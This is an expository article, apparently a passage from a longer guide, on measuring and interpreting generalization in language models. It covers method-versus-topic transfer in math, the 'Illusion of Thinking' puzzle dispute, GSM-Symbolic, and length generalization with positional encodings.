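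Another difficulty is that estimating λ requires correct answers for the test data. With the questions about hours on a clock, d can be 0 even though no single model can get both those and ordinary sums right, so all of the difference is in λ. Liang and colleagues use a related measure, the largest difference between training and test error for any model in the class. This measure includes changes in the correct answers, so computing it also requires correct answers for the test data.

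Another approach is geometric. A model interpolates if a new input lies inside the convex hull of its training data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Otherwise it extrapolates. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this distinction breaks down for data with many dimensions, because the number of examples needed to enclose new points grows exponentially. For points spread evenly through a ball, the threshold is roughly

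N = 2^(d/2) / d

where d is now the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples, and even a small image has several hundred dimensions.

The same problem occurs in a network's internal representations. Balestriero and colleagues took an image classifier that represents each picture with 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lay inside the hull of the training images, but when they used 30, only 1% did. Image classifiers perform very well on such test sets, so being outside the hull doesn't indicate that a model will fail.

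The hull is more useful when there are only a few dimensions and each has a clear meaning. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns to reach goals on the black squares of a chessboard and is then tested on goals on the white ones. The test goals are all new, but the agent may succeed by interpolating between goals from training. For a harder test, Moeini and colleagues put most goals and obstacles near the center of the map in training and near the edges in the test.

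They support this choice with a proof that the total variation distance between the two sets approaches 1 as the goals and obstacles become more concentrated. But the distance is exactly 1 in the chessboard example, since no square is both black and white. Their test is better than the chessboard one because the new goals lie beyond the old ones, a difference that total variation doesn't measure.

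For text, researchers often use embedding similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent two texts. Zhao and colleagues measure changes of format this way, comparing a test prompt with the most similar prompt in training. But it's hard to know which similarities the numbers reflect. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) examines a related method that scores texts by the distance between a model's internal representations. On a set of spam messages, one such score separated unusual texts from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.919, but it was mostly detecting length. When the comparison included only texts of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, barely better than guessing.

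When the training data are secret, the model itself can provide a rough measure of distance. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text. This assumes that a model that fits its training data well will assign low probability to unfamiliar text, and the paper checks the assumption with OLMo, a model family with public training data. But unfamiliar text can also have low perplexity if it is predictable. For example, pages that repeat one word a thousand times are probably rare in training, but their perplexity is low after the first few lines. Perplexity also combines every kind of unfamiliarity into one number, so a high value could reflect a rare name or a new kind of problem.

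Research on compositional generalization has a measure of its own, compound divergence, which compares how often combinations of familiar parts occur.

### Varying one dimension at a time

Keeping the four dimensions separate and changing one by known amounts is more informative. For length, this means reporting accuracy at 20, 21, 25, 30, 50 and 100 digits instead of averaging over them. A reader can then see whether the model fails as soon as it passes the training range or gets worse gradually. The change in length is measured in digits, and it doesn't have to be comparable with a change of wording.

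The same approach works for any quantity that a researcher can set. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses a task in which a model draws a graph by connecting two numbers whenever they differ by more than a threshold, which is 30 in training. The researchers also tested several other distributions that required the same skill, and a model fine-tuned on composed tasks did better than the original model on all of them. Results across a series of changes are harder to attribute to one lucky choice of test.

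The other dimensions have to stay the same, which is hard when two properties are correlated, as length and unusualness were in the spam messages. If a researcher can't hold the second property constant, the next best option is to compare only examples that match on it, as *Useful Features, Backward Scores* does with length.

Some dimensions, such as topic and solution method, are categories with no unit of distance, so we can't say that combinatorics is three steps from probability. But we can still test whether topic or solution method matters more by changing one while holding the other fixed.

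### Mathematical topic against solution method

In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (October 2026), Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues studied whether training on problems with the same topic or problems with the same method helps a model more in solving a given kind of problem.

The study used two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), and two methods, invariant reasoning and double counting. Invariant reasoning means finding something that stays the same. For example, if you write the numbers from 1 to 10 on a board and keep replacing two of them with their sum until one number is left, that number must be 55, because the total never changes. Double counting means counting the same things in two ways. If ten people at a party each shake hands with three others, counting by person gives 30, but each handshake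 involves two people, so there were 15 handshakes.

Crossing the topics with the methods gives four sets of problems. Goudarzi and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each set and then used every set in turn as the test:

| Test set | Training set with the same method | Training set with the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| probability, invariant | combinatorics, invariant | probability, double counting |
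| probability, double counting | combinatorics, double counting | probability, invariant |
| combinatorics, invariant | probability, invariant | combinatorics, double counting |
| combinatorics, double counting | probability, double counting | combinatorics, invariant |

In the claim record, the same-method condition changes the context and keeps the structure, while the same-topic condition does the reverse. Both conditions use the same test problems, so a difference in their results can't come from one test being harder.

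The rotation also protects against a less obvious error. Suppose the solutions in one training set happen to be clearer than the rest. With a single comparison, that could decide the result. Goudarzi and colleagues write a model's accuracy after training on set σ and testing on set τ as

A(σ → τ) = μ + u_σ + v_τ + w_στ

Here μ is a general average, u is the quality of the training set, v is the ease of the test set, and w is whatever is specific to the pair. Within each row of the table, v is the same for both conditions, so it cancels. Each training set appears once in each column, so u cancels when we average over the rows. This leaves only w, which includes the effect of sharing a method or a topic.

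For instance, suppose training on either set with invariant solutions adds 6 points on any test. This raises the same-method condition by 6 points in the two rows with invariant tests and the same-topic condition by 6 points in the other two, so the average difference between the conditions doesn't change.

Each set in the dataset had 500 problems, all written by a language model. Three other models classified the solutions by method, and Goudarzi and colleagues kept only the problems on which all three agreed. They then trained five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 450 problems from each set, three times with different random seeds.

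Training on the same method as the test gave better results than training on the same topic in all 20 combinations of model and test set. The average advantage ranged from 8.2 percentage points for Gemma to 16.2 for Qwen, with a mean of 10.8. On combinatorics problems with invariant solutions, Llama's score rose from 0.8% to 25.7% after training on the same method, but only to 6.4% after training on the same topic. Qwen got worse on every test set after training on the same topic.

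A second experiment used number theory and geometry as the topics. The methods were complement reasoning (counting the cases you don't want and subtracting them) and the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two). Sharing the method was again better in all 20 combinations, by 14.3 points on average.

A researcher who used embeddings to decide which training set was nearer to the test would have chosen the worse one in both experiments. In the first, the average similarity between a test problem and its nearest training problem was 0.739 when they shared a topic and 0.705 when they shared a method. In the second, the averages were 0.727 for a shared topic and 0.544 for a shared method. A measure based on shared words ranked the training sets the same way.

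However, the comparison covers only the problem statements. The models also learned from worked solutions, and two double-counting solutions may well use similar phrases even when one is about dice and the other about committees. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of a shared method from the effect of shared wording in the solutions.

The advantage of sharing the method also differs greatly between methods, which the overall averages don't show. In the second experiment, it averages about 25 points on pigeonhole problems and less than 4 on complement problems. A shared method may matter much more for pigeonhole problems, or pigeonhole solutions may be better training material, which would raise the advantage on pigeonhole tests and lower it on complement tests. The rotation removes this effect from the overall average but not from the results for each method, as Goudarzi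 and colleagues acknowledge about similar differences in their first experiment.

Even for the average, the cancellation requires the effects to be additive. That is doubtful for models that start near 0%, because a poor training set can't lower their scores much further. The consistent results for Qwen, which started between 27% and 66% in the second experiment, reduce this concern.

Goudarzi and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 150 to 450, using one seed. Over that range, the gain over the original model grew from 9.7 to 13.3 points when the training and test problems shared a method, but stayed at about 2 points when they shared a topic. A developer trying to improve results on an unfamiliar kind of probability problem would therefore probably gain more from problems in another subject that use the right method than from more probability problems that use the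 wrong one.

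## Deciding what a pass or a failure shows

Suppose the adding model, fine-tuned on sums of up to 20 digits, gets 70% of 30-digit sums right. This doesn't show that anything transferred from the fine-tuning, because the model might have scored 70% before being fine-tuned. A score of 0% wouldn't rule out transfer either, since the model might add correctly but write its answers in a format the scoring program can't read. The fourth step is therefore to compare the score with results from other conditions.

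### Four controls

- **Performance before training.** The researcher gives the same test to the model before fine-tuning. If the score was already 65%, fine-tuning added only 5 points.
- **Performance on familiar cases.** The researcher also tests new sums of up to 20 digits. If the model gets 71% of these right, the extra length costs it almost nothing, and most of its errors have some other cause.
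- **Comparison with and without the earlier learning.** A second copy of the model trains for equally long on something else, such as putting lists in alphabetical order. If it improves just as much on 30-digit sums, the practice in addition wasn't what helped. Perhaps both copies just got used to giving short answers.
- **A version with a hint.** For the invoice test, the researcher compares the plain request with one that says to add the amounts. If the hint raises the score from 20% to 90%, the model could add but often didn't recognize that it should, like most people in Gick and Holyoak's radiation problem. If the hint changes nothing, the model probably has trouble carrying out the method.

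*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) used a careful version of the third control. Its AI agents study simulated systems, such as populations that compete for food, by buying experiments on a limited budget. Each agent then writes a program to predict how the system behaves under new conditions. A fresh copy of the agent then studies a second system that shares a mechanism with the first. Agents that started with a correct program for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts (36%), while agents without a correct program solved it in 5 of 64 (8%).

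Any correct program might help, if only as an example of how to write one, so Ji and colleagues added a control system that differed from the related one only in lacking the shared mechanism. On the control system, the counts were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64, which suggests that the help came from the shared mechanism. But hardly any agent solved the control system, so a more general benefit would have been hard to detect. Some agents had also discovered their correct program themselves, and these may have been the better agents to begin with.

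### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, on four puzzles that can be made larger.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move n disks from one peg to another, using a third, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
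| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs and a two-person boat |
| Blocks World | restack n blocks in a given order | roughly proportional to n |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the models mostly failed, and with more disks their accuracy fell to about zero. In River Crossing, Claude typically made a mistake by the fourth move, even with only three pairs. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but they wrote less as they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of room left. Shojaee and colleagues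 concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. One objection was that the longer answers don't fit within the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. This can't explain the failures at eight disks, where a solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stop early by choice, citing a model that wrote it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. But in Shojaee and colleagues' eight-disk tests, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50, and a wrong move is an error even if the model would have stopped soon afterwards.

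Lawsen's objection about River Crossing was clearly right. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. The revised paper leaves them out, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The failures on the three-pair puzzle remain, and that puzzle is solvable.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They were very accurate, though he ran too few trials for strong statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that a teacher who asks for an integral by hand isn't interested in what software can do. Both tests are legitimate. A program shows that the model can state a method, perhaps from memory, while a list of 255 moves also shows whether it can carry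 out the method without error.

### What a sudden collapse can mean

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, propose that accuracy should fall gradually if models reason and abruptly if they only match patterns. Their own arithmetic is a reason to doubt this. A model that gets each move right with probability p completes L moves with probability pᴸ. With p = 0.99, it solves 73% of five-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and practically no ten-disk ones, even though its accuracy per move stays the same.

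A constant error rate doesn't quite fit the results either. A model that solves 97% of five-disk puzzles makes about one error per 1,000 moves, so it should still solve about 77% of eight-disk puzzles. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest instead that tiny errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise level r and the number of directions in which an error can go. If there are two directions, it simplifies to

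a = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

Here a is the accuracy and c measures the length of the task, for example in moves. With an invented noise level of r = 0.0001, accuracy is nearly 100% for 31 moves, 46% for 127 and 14% for 255. The model is the same at all three lengths, even though the drop in accuracy looks very much like a collapse of reasoning.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the idea by asking three models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They gave the models a simple rule for which disk to move and labeled the disks in random order, so that a memorized solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the predicted curve. This fit shows that a sharp drop is poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. It doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, since other processes could produce a similar curve, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5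 Pro on ordinary addition.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt as a hint. It made little difference in the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, which they take as evidence that the models struggle to execute logical steps. That conclusion is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, but the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries moves one after another and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so the hint doesn't separate finding a method from carrying it out.

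Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, fixed this by supplying the best strategy for both puzzles. They also had models make one move per prompt, without seeing their earlier moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping (also called Checker Jumping), most moves were nearly free of errors, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time, and these moves differed between the models. So two similar-looking collapses can have different causes, and a researcher has to check individual moves to tell them apart.

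### Later reruns and the fields in dispute

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the model to solve the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, each starting from the current position, so no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks, which is further evidence against output limits as the main explanation.

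The River Crossing tests used only puzzles with a solution. Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The larger puzzle is easy because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. This method doesn't work with a three-person boat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a change in the boat's capacity should be classified as a change in structure, not size.

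Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further with the Tower of Hanoi. Their system solved it with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used a separate model call for each move, discarded responses with warning signs such as a wrong format, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independently right with probability p, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

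pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four gives 99%. Voting doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, as on the difficult moves in Checkers Jumping.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, each at several levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed stable in River Crossing, where most of the others often collapsed. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse.

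Their Sudoku results show why familiar cases matter. The first level is meant to check that a model understands the rules and the answer format, but only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 passed it. The other four models failed it, so their failures on harder Sudokus give no evidence about the effect of difficulty.

The dispute turns mainly on five fields of the claim record:

| Field | Point in dispute | Relevant result |
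|---|---|---|
| Transferred content | stating a method or carrying it out | models that fail to list the moves for 8 disks can write a program for 15 |
| Size | whether more pieces make a puzzle harder | 100 pairs are easy with a four-person boat |
| Structure | whether the puzzle's solution changes with its size | with a three-person boat, five pairs are hard and six are impossible |
| Help given | whether algorithms, fresh prompts, voting and programming tools count | an algorithm in the prompt barely helps, but separate calls and voting allow a million correct moves |
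| Measure | whether one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong | a low rate of errors can bring the share of perfect answers close to zero |

The reference training is also unknown. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, but they couldn't check.

The claim "Reasoning models fail on large puzzles" specifies none of these fields. A much safer claim is that several models from early 2025, working without tools, rarely listed all 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error.

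### Changed names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested whether models that did well on school math problems would still do well when the problems were changed slightly. They turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates so that a program could replace the names and numbers. They then made 50 versions of each problem and gave the resulting 50 tests of 100 problems to 25 models.

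Changing a name affects only a problem's surface form, while changing a number also changes the answer but not the solution method. GPT-4o scored 95% on the original 100 problems and averaged 94.9% on the new versions, while the much smaller Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79.1%. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated such variation as a sign that models don't reason reliably.

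Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that scores on such small tests vary by chance anyway. If a model has a 79.1% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is

√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 0.041

or about 4.1 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 18 points. A gap of 12 points is therefore no evidence that Gemma2-9b is unusually sensitive to names and numbers.

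Its drop of nearly 8 points from the original problems is harder to dismiss. The scores on the 50 tests had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the original score is 2.6 standard deviations above their average. A gap that large would be unusual for a single model but is less surprising for one picked out of 25. Memorized test problems could explain a real drop. If the new numbers tend to be larger, harder arithmetic could also explain it, and the size of the problem has changed too.

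Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger effects when they added an irrelevant remark to a problem, for instance that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview. Chance can't explain drops this large, but the remark changes more than the surface form, because the model now has to decide which information to ignore. The models barely improved when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark, so they probably didn't fail because they lacked a method for solving it.

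These results are now mostly of historical interest. Even in 2024, new names and numbers did not meaningfully lower GPT-4o's performance, and the leading models have since become much better at mathematics.

### Causal transfer in people and models

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models with and without earlier learning. The task is set in a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. On each attempt, the person or model moves two levers and then tries the door. The goal is to find all three working combinations within 30 attempts.

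In rooms with a "common cause" structure, one lever always comes first and any of three others can follow it. In rooms with a "common effect" structure, any of three levers can come first and one other lever always follows. The positions, colors and labels of the levers change between rooms, so the claim record lists the surface form as changed and the structure as the same.

Xiang and colleagues tested four models with 30 runs per structure. In the transfer condition, the prompt also contained the three solutions to an earlier room with the same structure. The figures for people come from a 2018 experiment by Edmonds and colleagues. The main measure was the number of attempts needed to find all the solutions:

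| Group | Attempts without earlier learning | Attempts with earlier learning | Change in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10% (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% (not significant) |

People with earlier experience needed 5.0 attempts to find the first solution, compared with 9.0 for people without it. Earlier experience didn't help any model find its first solution significantly faster. Gemini and DeepSeek benefited only on the second solution, where Gemini's attempts fell from 3.3 to 1.1 and DeepSeek's from 7.5 to 5.6. Claude and GPT-5.2 showed no significant benefit on either solution.

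Xiang and colleagues conclude that people carry over an abstract causal structure, while models first have to connect it to the levers in the new room. They call the gap qualitative, but the experiment is weak evidence for such a strong claim. People had explored an earlier room themselves, whereas the models only read a description of its solutions, so people may also have learned useful general things about the task, such as how the levers respond.

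Knowing the structure also helps much more after the first solution. In a common-cause room, someone who has found one working pair knows to keep the first lever and replace the second. Before that, they know such a lever exists but not which one it is. A perfectly rational agent might therefore show much of the benefit after its first solution. Gemini also had less room to improve, because without any earlier learning it needed only 4.75 attempts for its first solution, slightly fewer than people needed with earlier learning.

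A useful control would give some people and models earlier experience with the other structure. If this helped them find the first solution just as much, the benefit would come from familiarity with the task. Claude's nonsignificant result doesn't show that it failed to benefit, because its average improvement was almost as large as Gemini's but its scores varied much more.

### A checklist for interpreting results

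| Error of interpretation | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Crediting the training with an ability the model already had | The model scored about as well before the training. |
| Blaming the new feature of a test for a general weakness | The model also fails on familiar or very easy cases. |
| Crediting a specific lesson with the benefits of any practice | Unrelated training of the same length helps as much. |
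| Concluding that a model can't use a method when it only failed to recognize that the method applied | A hint that names the method raises the score sharply. |
| Mistaking slips in a long task for ignorance of the method | The model states the method correctly and gets most single steps right. |
| Counting an impossible task as a failure of reasoning | A proof or an exhaustive search finds no solution. |
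| Counting a cut-off answer as a wrong one | Every step is correct up to the point where the answer stops. |
| Crediting the model alone with what a larger system achieved | The score falls when the researcher removes the tools, the voting or the fresh prompts. |
| Treating chance variation as sensitivity to wording | The scores vary no more than expected for a test of that length. |
| Treating a nonsignificant result as proof of no transfer | The confidence interval still includes a benefit large enough to matter. |

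## Applying the record to length generalization

Length generalization is success on inputs longer than any seen in training. A longer input differs from a shorter one in several ways at once, so stating only the two lengths, such as 20 digits in training and 100 in the test, is less precise than it looks. Studies that seem to contradict each other have often changed different things.

### What changes when a sum gets longer

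Suppose a model learned addition from sums of up to 20 digits, with one token per digit, and now has to add two 100-digit numbers.

| What changes | Two 20-digit numbers | Two 100-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the question | 42 | 202 |
| Last position, including the answer | about 63 | about 303 |
| Columns to add | 20 | 100 |
| Average number of carries that travel through at least two more columns | 0.08 | 0.44 |
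| Share of totals exactly right if each digit has a 99.9% chance of being right | 98% | 90% |

A longer question gives the model more digits to choose from when it selects the next two to add, and most of the tokens are in positions that never occurred in training. The model also has to add more columns, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Carry chains get longer too, but slowly. Fewer than half of random 100-digit sums contain a carry that travels through two columns beyond the one where it starts, and a training set of 20 million shorter sums includes plenty of longer chains.

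Researchers can change some of these separately. Putting blank tokens in front of a 20-digit sum moves it to later positions without adding columns. The numbers in 55,555 + 44,445 are only five digits long, but the sum has a longer carry chain than nearly all random 100-digit sums.

### How transformers represent position

The experiments below mostly use transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer updates a token's representation with a weighted average of information from other tokens, a step called attention. An average doesn't depend on order, so attention alone can't distinguish 12 from 21. Developers therefore usually add a positional encoding, which marks each token's position.

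Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared four common encodings with having none:

| Encoding | How it works | What happens beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | adds a vector for each position, either learned or computed from sine waves | a learned vector doesn't exist; a computed one is unfamiliar |
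| T5's relative bias | adds a learned number to the attention score for each distance between tokens | all distances above a threshold share one number |
| ALiBi | lowers the attention score in proportion to distance | the same rule applies and favors recent tokens |
| Rotary | rotates representations by an angle proportional to position, so that scores depend on distance | some rotations are unfamiliar |
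| None | adds nothing | nothing is unfamiliar except the number of tokens |

A language model can work without positional encoding because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that this is enough to recover positions. Suppose the first token holds a 1, all others hold a 0, and each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. At position t, the average is 1/t, and later parts of the network can compute t from that. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them.

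### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used models far weaker than today's, or small ones trained for a single task, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Anil, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of 3 to 40. The models did almost perfectly on the training lengths but poorly on longer strings, and larger models did hardly any better.

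To test whether untrained positions caused the failure, Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100% within the training range and no better than chance outside it. Neither extra tokens nor new positions can explain the failures outside that range. The models seem to have counted the 1s and learned a separate answer for each count they had seen, which doesn't help with a new count. They also failed on strings with fewer than ten 1s, which are neither longer nor harder than the training strings.

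A second task gave a similar result. The models read short programs that assign values to variables and had to give the final value of one variable. The number of lines mattered less than the length of the longest chain of variables in which each depends on the one before. After training on programs of up to 16 lines, a model did well on programs with more lines if this chain was no longer than in training.

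Fine-tuning the models to write out intermediate steps didn't solve the problem, even when padding kept the token count and relevant distances the same. On longer inputs, the models made mistakes even in the early steps. But when parity was rephrased as coin flips, a pretrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt often solved problems with 20 flips, though the examples had only four.

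Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and the older benchmark SCAN. Most tasks used lengths up to 20 in training and up to 40 in testing. Nearly all the models mastered the training lengths. On longer inputs, models without positional encoding ranked best on average, followed by those with T5's relative bias, while those with absolute and rotary encodings did poorly. However, a highly ranked model can still have low accuracy, and on addition the improvement in length was small.

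Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, got much further with addition. They trained on sums of up to 40 digits, and their best model got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. This took four techniques. They used FIRE, an encoding that learns how attention should depend on the distance between tokens, and assigned random position numbers in training so that the model would see high ones before the test. They wrote the ones digit first, because carries start there. They also added index hints, letters that mark matching digits, so that 42 + 39 became "a4b2 + a3b9". Without the hints, none of the encodings worked on longer sums.

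The 98% comes from the best of ten runs. All ten had almost no training error and perfect accuracy on familiar lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied greatly. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training examples, was enough to cause this variation. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes some runs as near perfect at 100 digits and others as scoring 0% at 90 digits. Reporting only the best run hides this variation, because if each run has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the best of ten will be a success 89% of the time.

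Training length also mattered a great deal. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on sums of up to 10 digits didn't generalize to longer ones, while those trained on up to 20 digits generalized to 25, up to 30 to 45, and up to 40 to 100. Errors were no more common in sums with carries than in sums without them. Apart from two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90% of the wrong totals had a single wrong digit, so the length of the answer was probably a bigger problem than long carry chains.

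McLeish and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 20 digits and reached 100 digits in testing. They suspected that models found it harder to line up the right digits than to add them, so they introduced Abacus Embeddings, which encode each digit's position within its number. In 482 + 137, written with the ones first, the 2 and the 7 get the same position vector, as do the 8 and the 3. On sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, the best models scored 99.1%, averaged over three runs rather than taken from the best of ten.

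During training, position numbering starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so a 20-digit number might use positions 57 to 76. In the test, numbering starts at 1, so the 100th digit gets a position vector that the model has already trained with. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't go beyond the positions seen in training, which end at 120 with these settings. The model did extend addition from 20 columns to 100, but the test included no new position vectors.

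### Whether models do better without positional encoding

Kazemnejad and colleagues concluded that models generalize to longer inputs better without positional encoding than with it. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a well-designed encoding is essential, and presented this as counter to the earlier finding. Here are the two claims in the form of the claim record:

| Field | Kazemnejad and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
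|---|---|---|
| Reference training | training from scratch, with 100,000 examples for most tasks | training from scratch on 30 million sums |
| Transferred content | methods for ten tasks | column addition |
| Size | mostly up to 20 in training and 40 in the test | up to 40 digits in training and 100 in the test |
| Structure | not checked | not checked for long carry chains |
| Surface form | unchanged | unchanged |
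| Context | unchanged | unchanged |
| Help given | none in the main comparison | letters that mark matching digits |
| Measure | average rank across tasks, with three runs each | share of totals with every digit right, in the best of ten runs |

The results mostly don't conflict. A model without positional encoding can outrank models with four common encodings on ten tasks and still lose to one with FIRE on addition, since FIRE wasn't one of those four. The studies also used different measures, and one gave its models extra help. Together, the results don't support the general advice to leave positional encoding out.

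In experiments reported in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that absolute encodings worked better than none. They point out that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained absolute encodings only on the early positions, so the later ones were new in the test. Huang and colleagues included every position in training. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends partly on whether the test positions were new, which readers can't tell from the training and test lengths alone.

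The record helped here, but it has no field for the positional encoding, which is what the dispute is about. It also omits that the digits were written in reverse, because the format was the same in training and test and the surface form was recorded as "unchanged".

### The RASP-L conjecture

Positional encoding can't fully explain length generalization, because some tasks extend to longer inputs much more easily than others. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tried to predict which tasks do. They used RASP-L, a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can compute. RASP-L leaves out operations they expected transformers to have trouble learning. Neither language allows loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

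They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. Someone can write that solution as a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training distribution.

The third condition is easy to overlook. If every training example of a counting task had exactly five numbers, the rule "stop after the fifth" would fit the data perfectly.

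Counting from one number to another satisfies all three conditions when the training lengths vary. To write the next token, the model finds the start and end numbers, then stops if it has just written the end number and otherwise adds one to the last number. This takes the same few operations for any length. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on sequences of 100.

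As far as anyone knows, parity doesn't satisfy the conditions. The obvious method goes through the string and updates a running answer at every bit, which requires a loop. Later results agree with the conjecture here. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) trained transformers on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On parity, the transformers did no better than guessing, with 49.9% accuracy using either ALiBi or a randomized rotary encoding. On checking whether brackets balance, with at most two levels of nesting, they scored 100% with ALiBi and 98.2% with the rotary encoding.

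The conjecture also fits the success of index hints. Ordinary addition has no known RASP-L program, but Zhou, Bradley and colleagues changed the format of addition and parity problems so that they could write RASP-L programs for them, and their models then generalized much better. So changing the format of the training and test problems together can make it easier for models to generalize to longer problems.

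Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and training may not find one even if it does exist. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together and may not settle on the short program.

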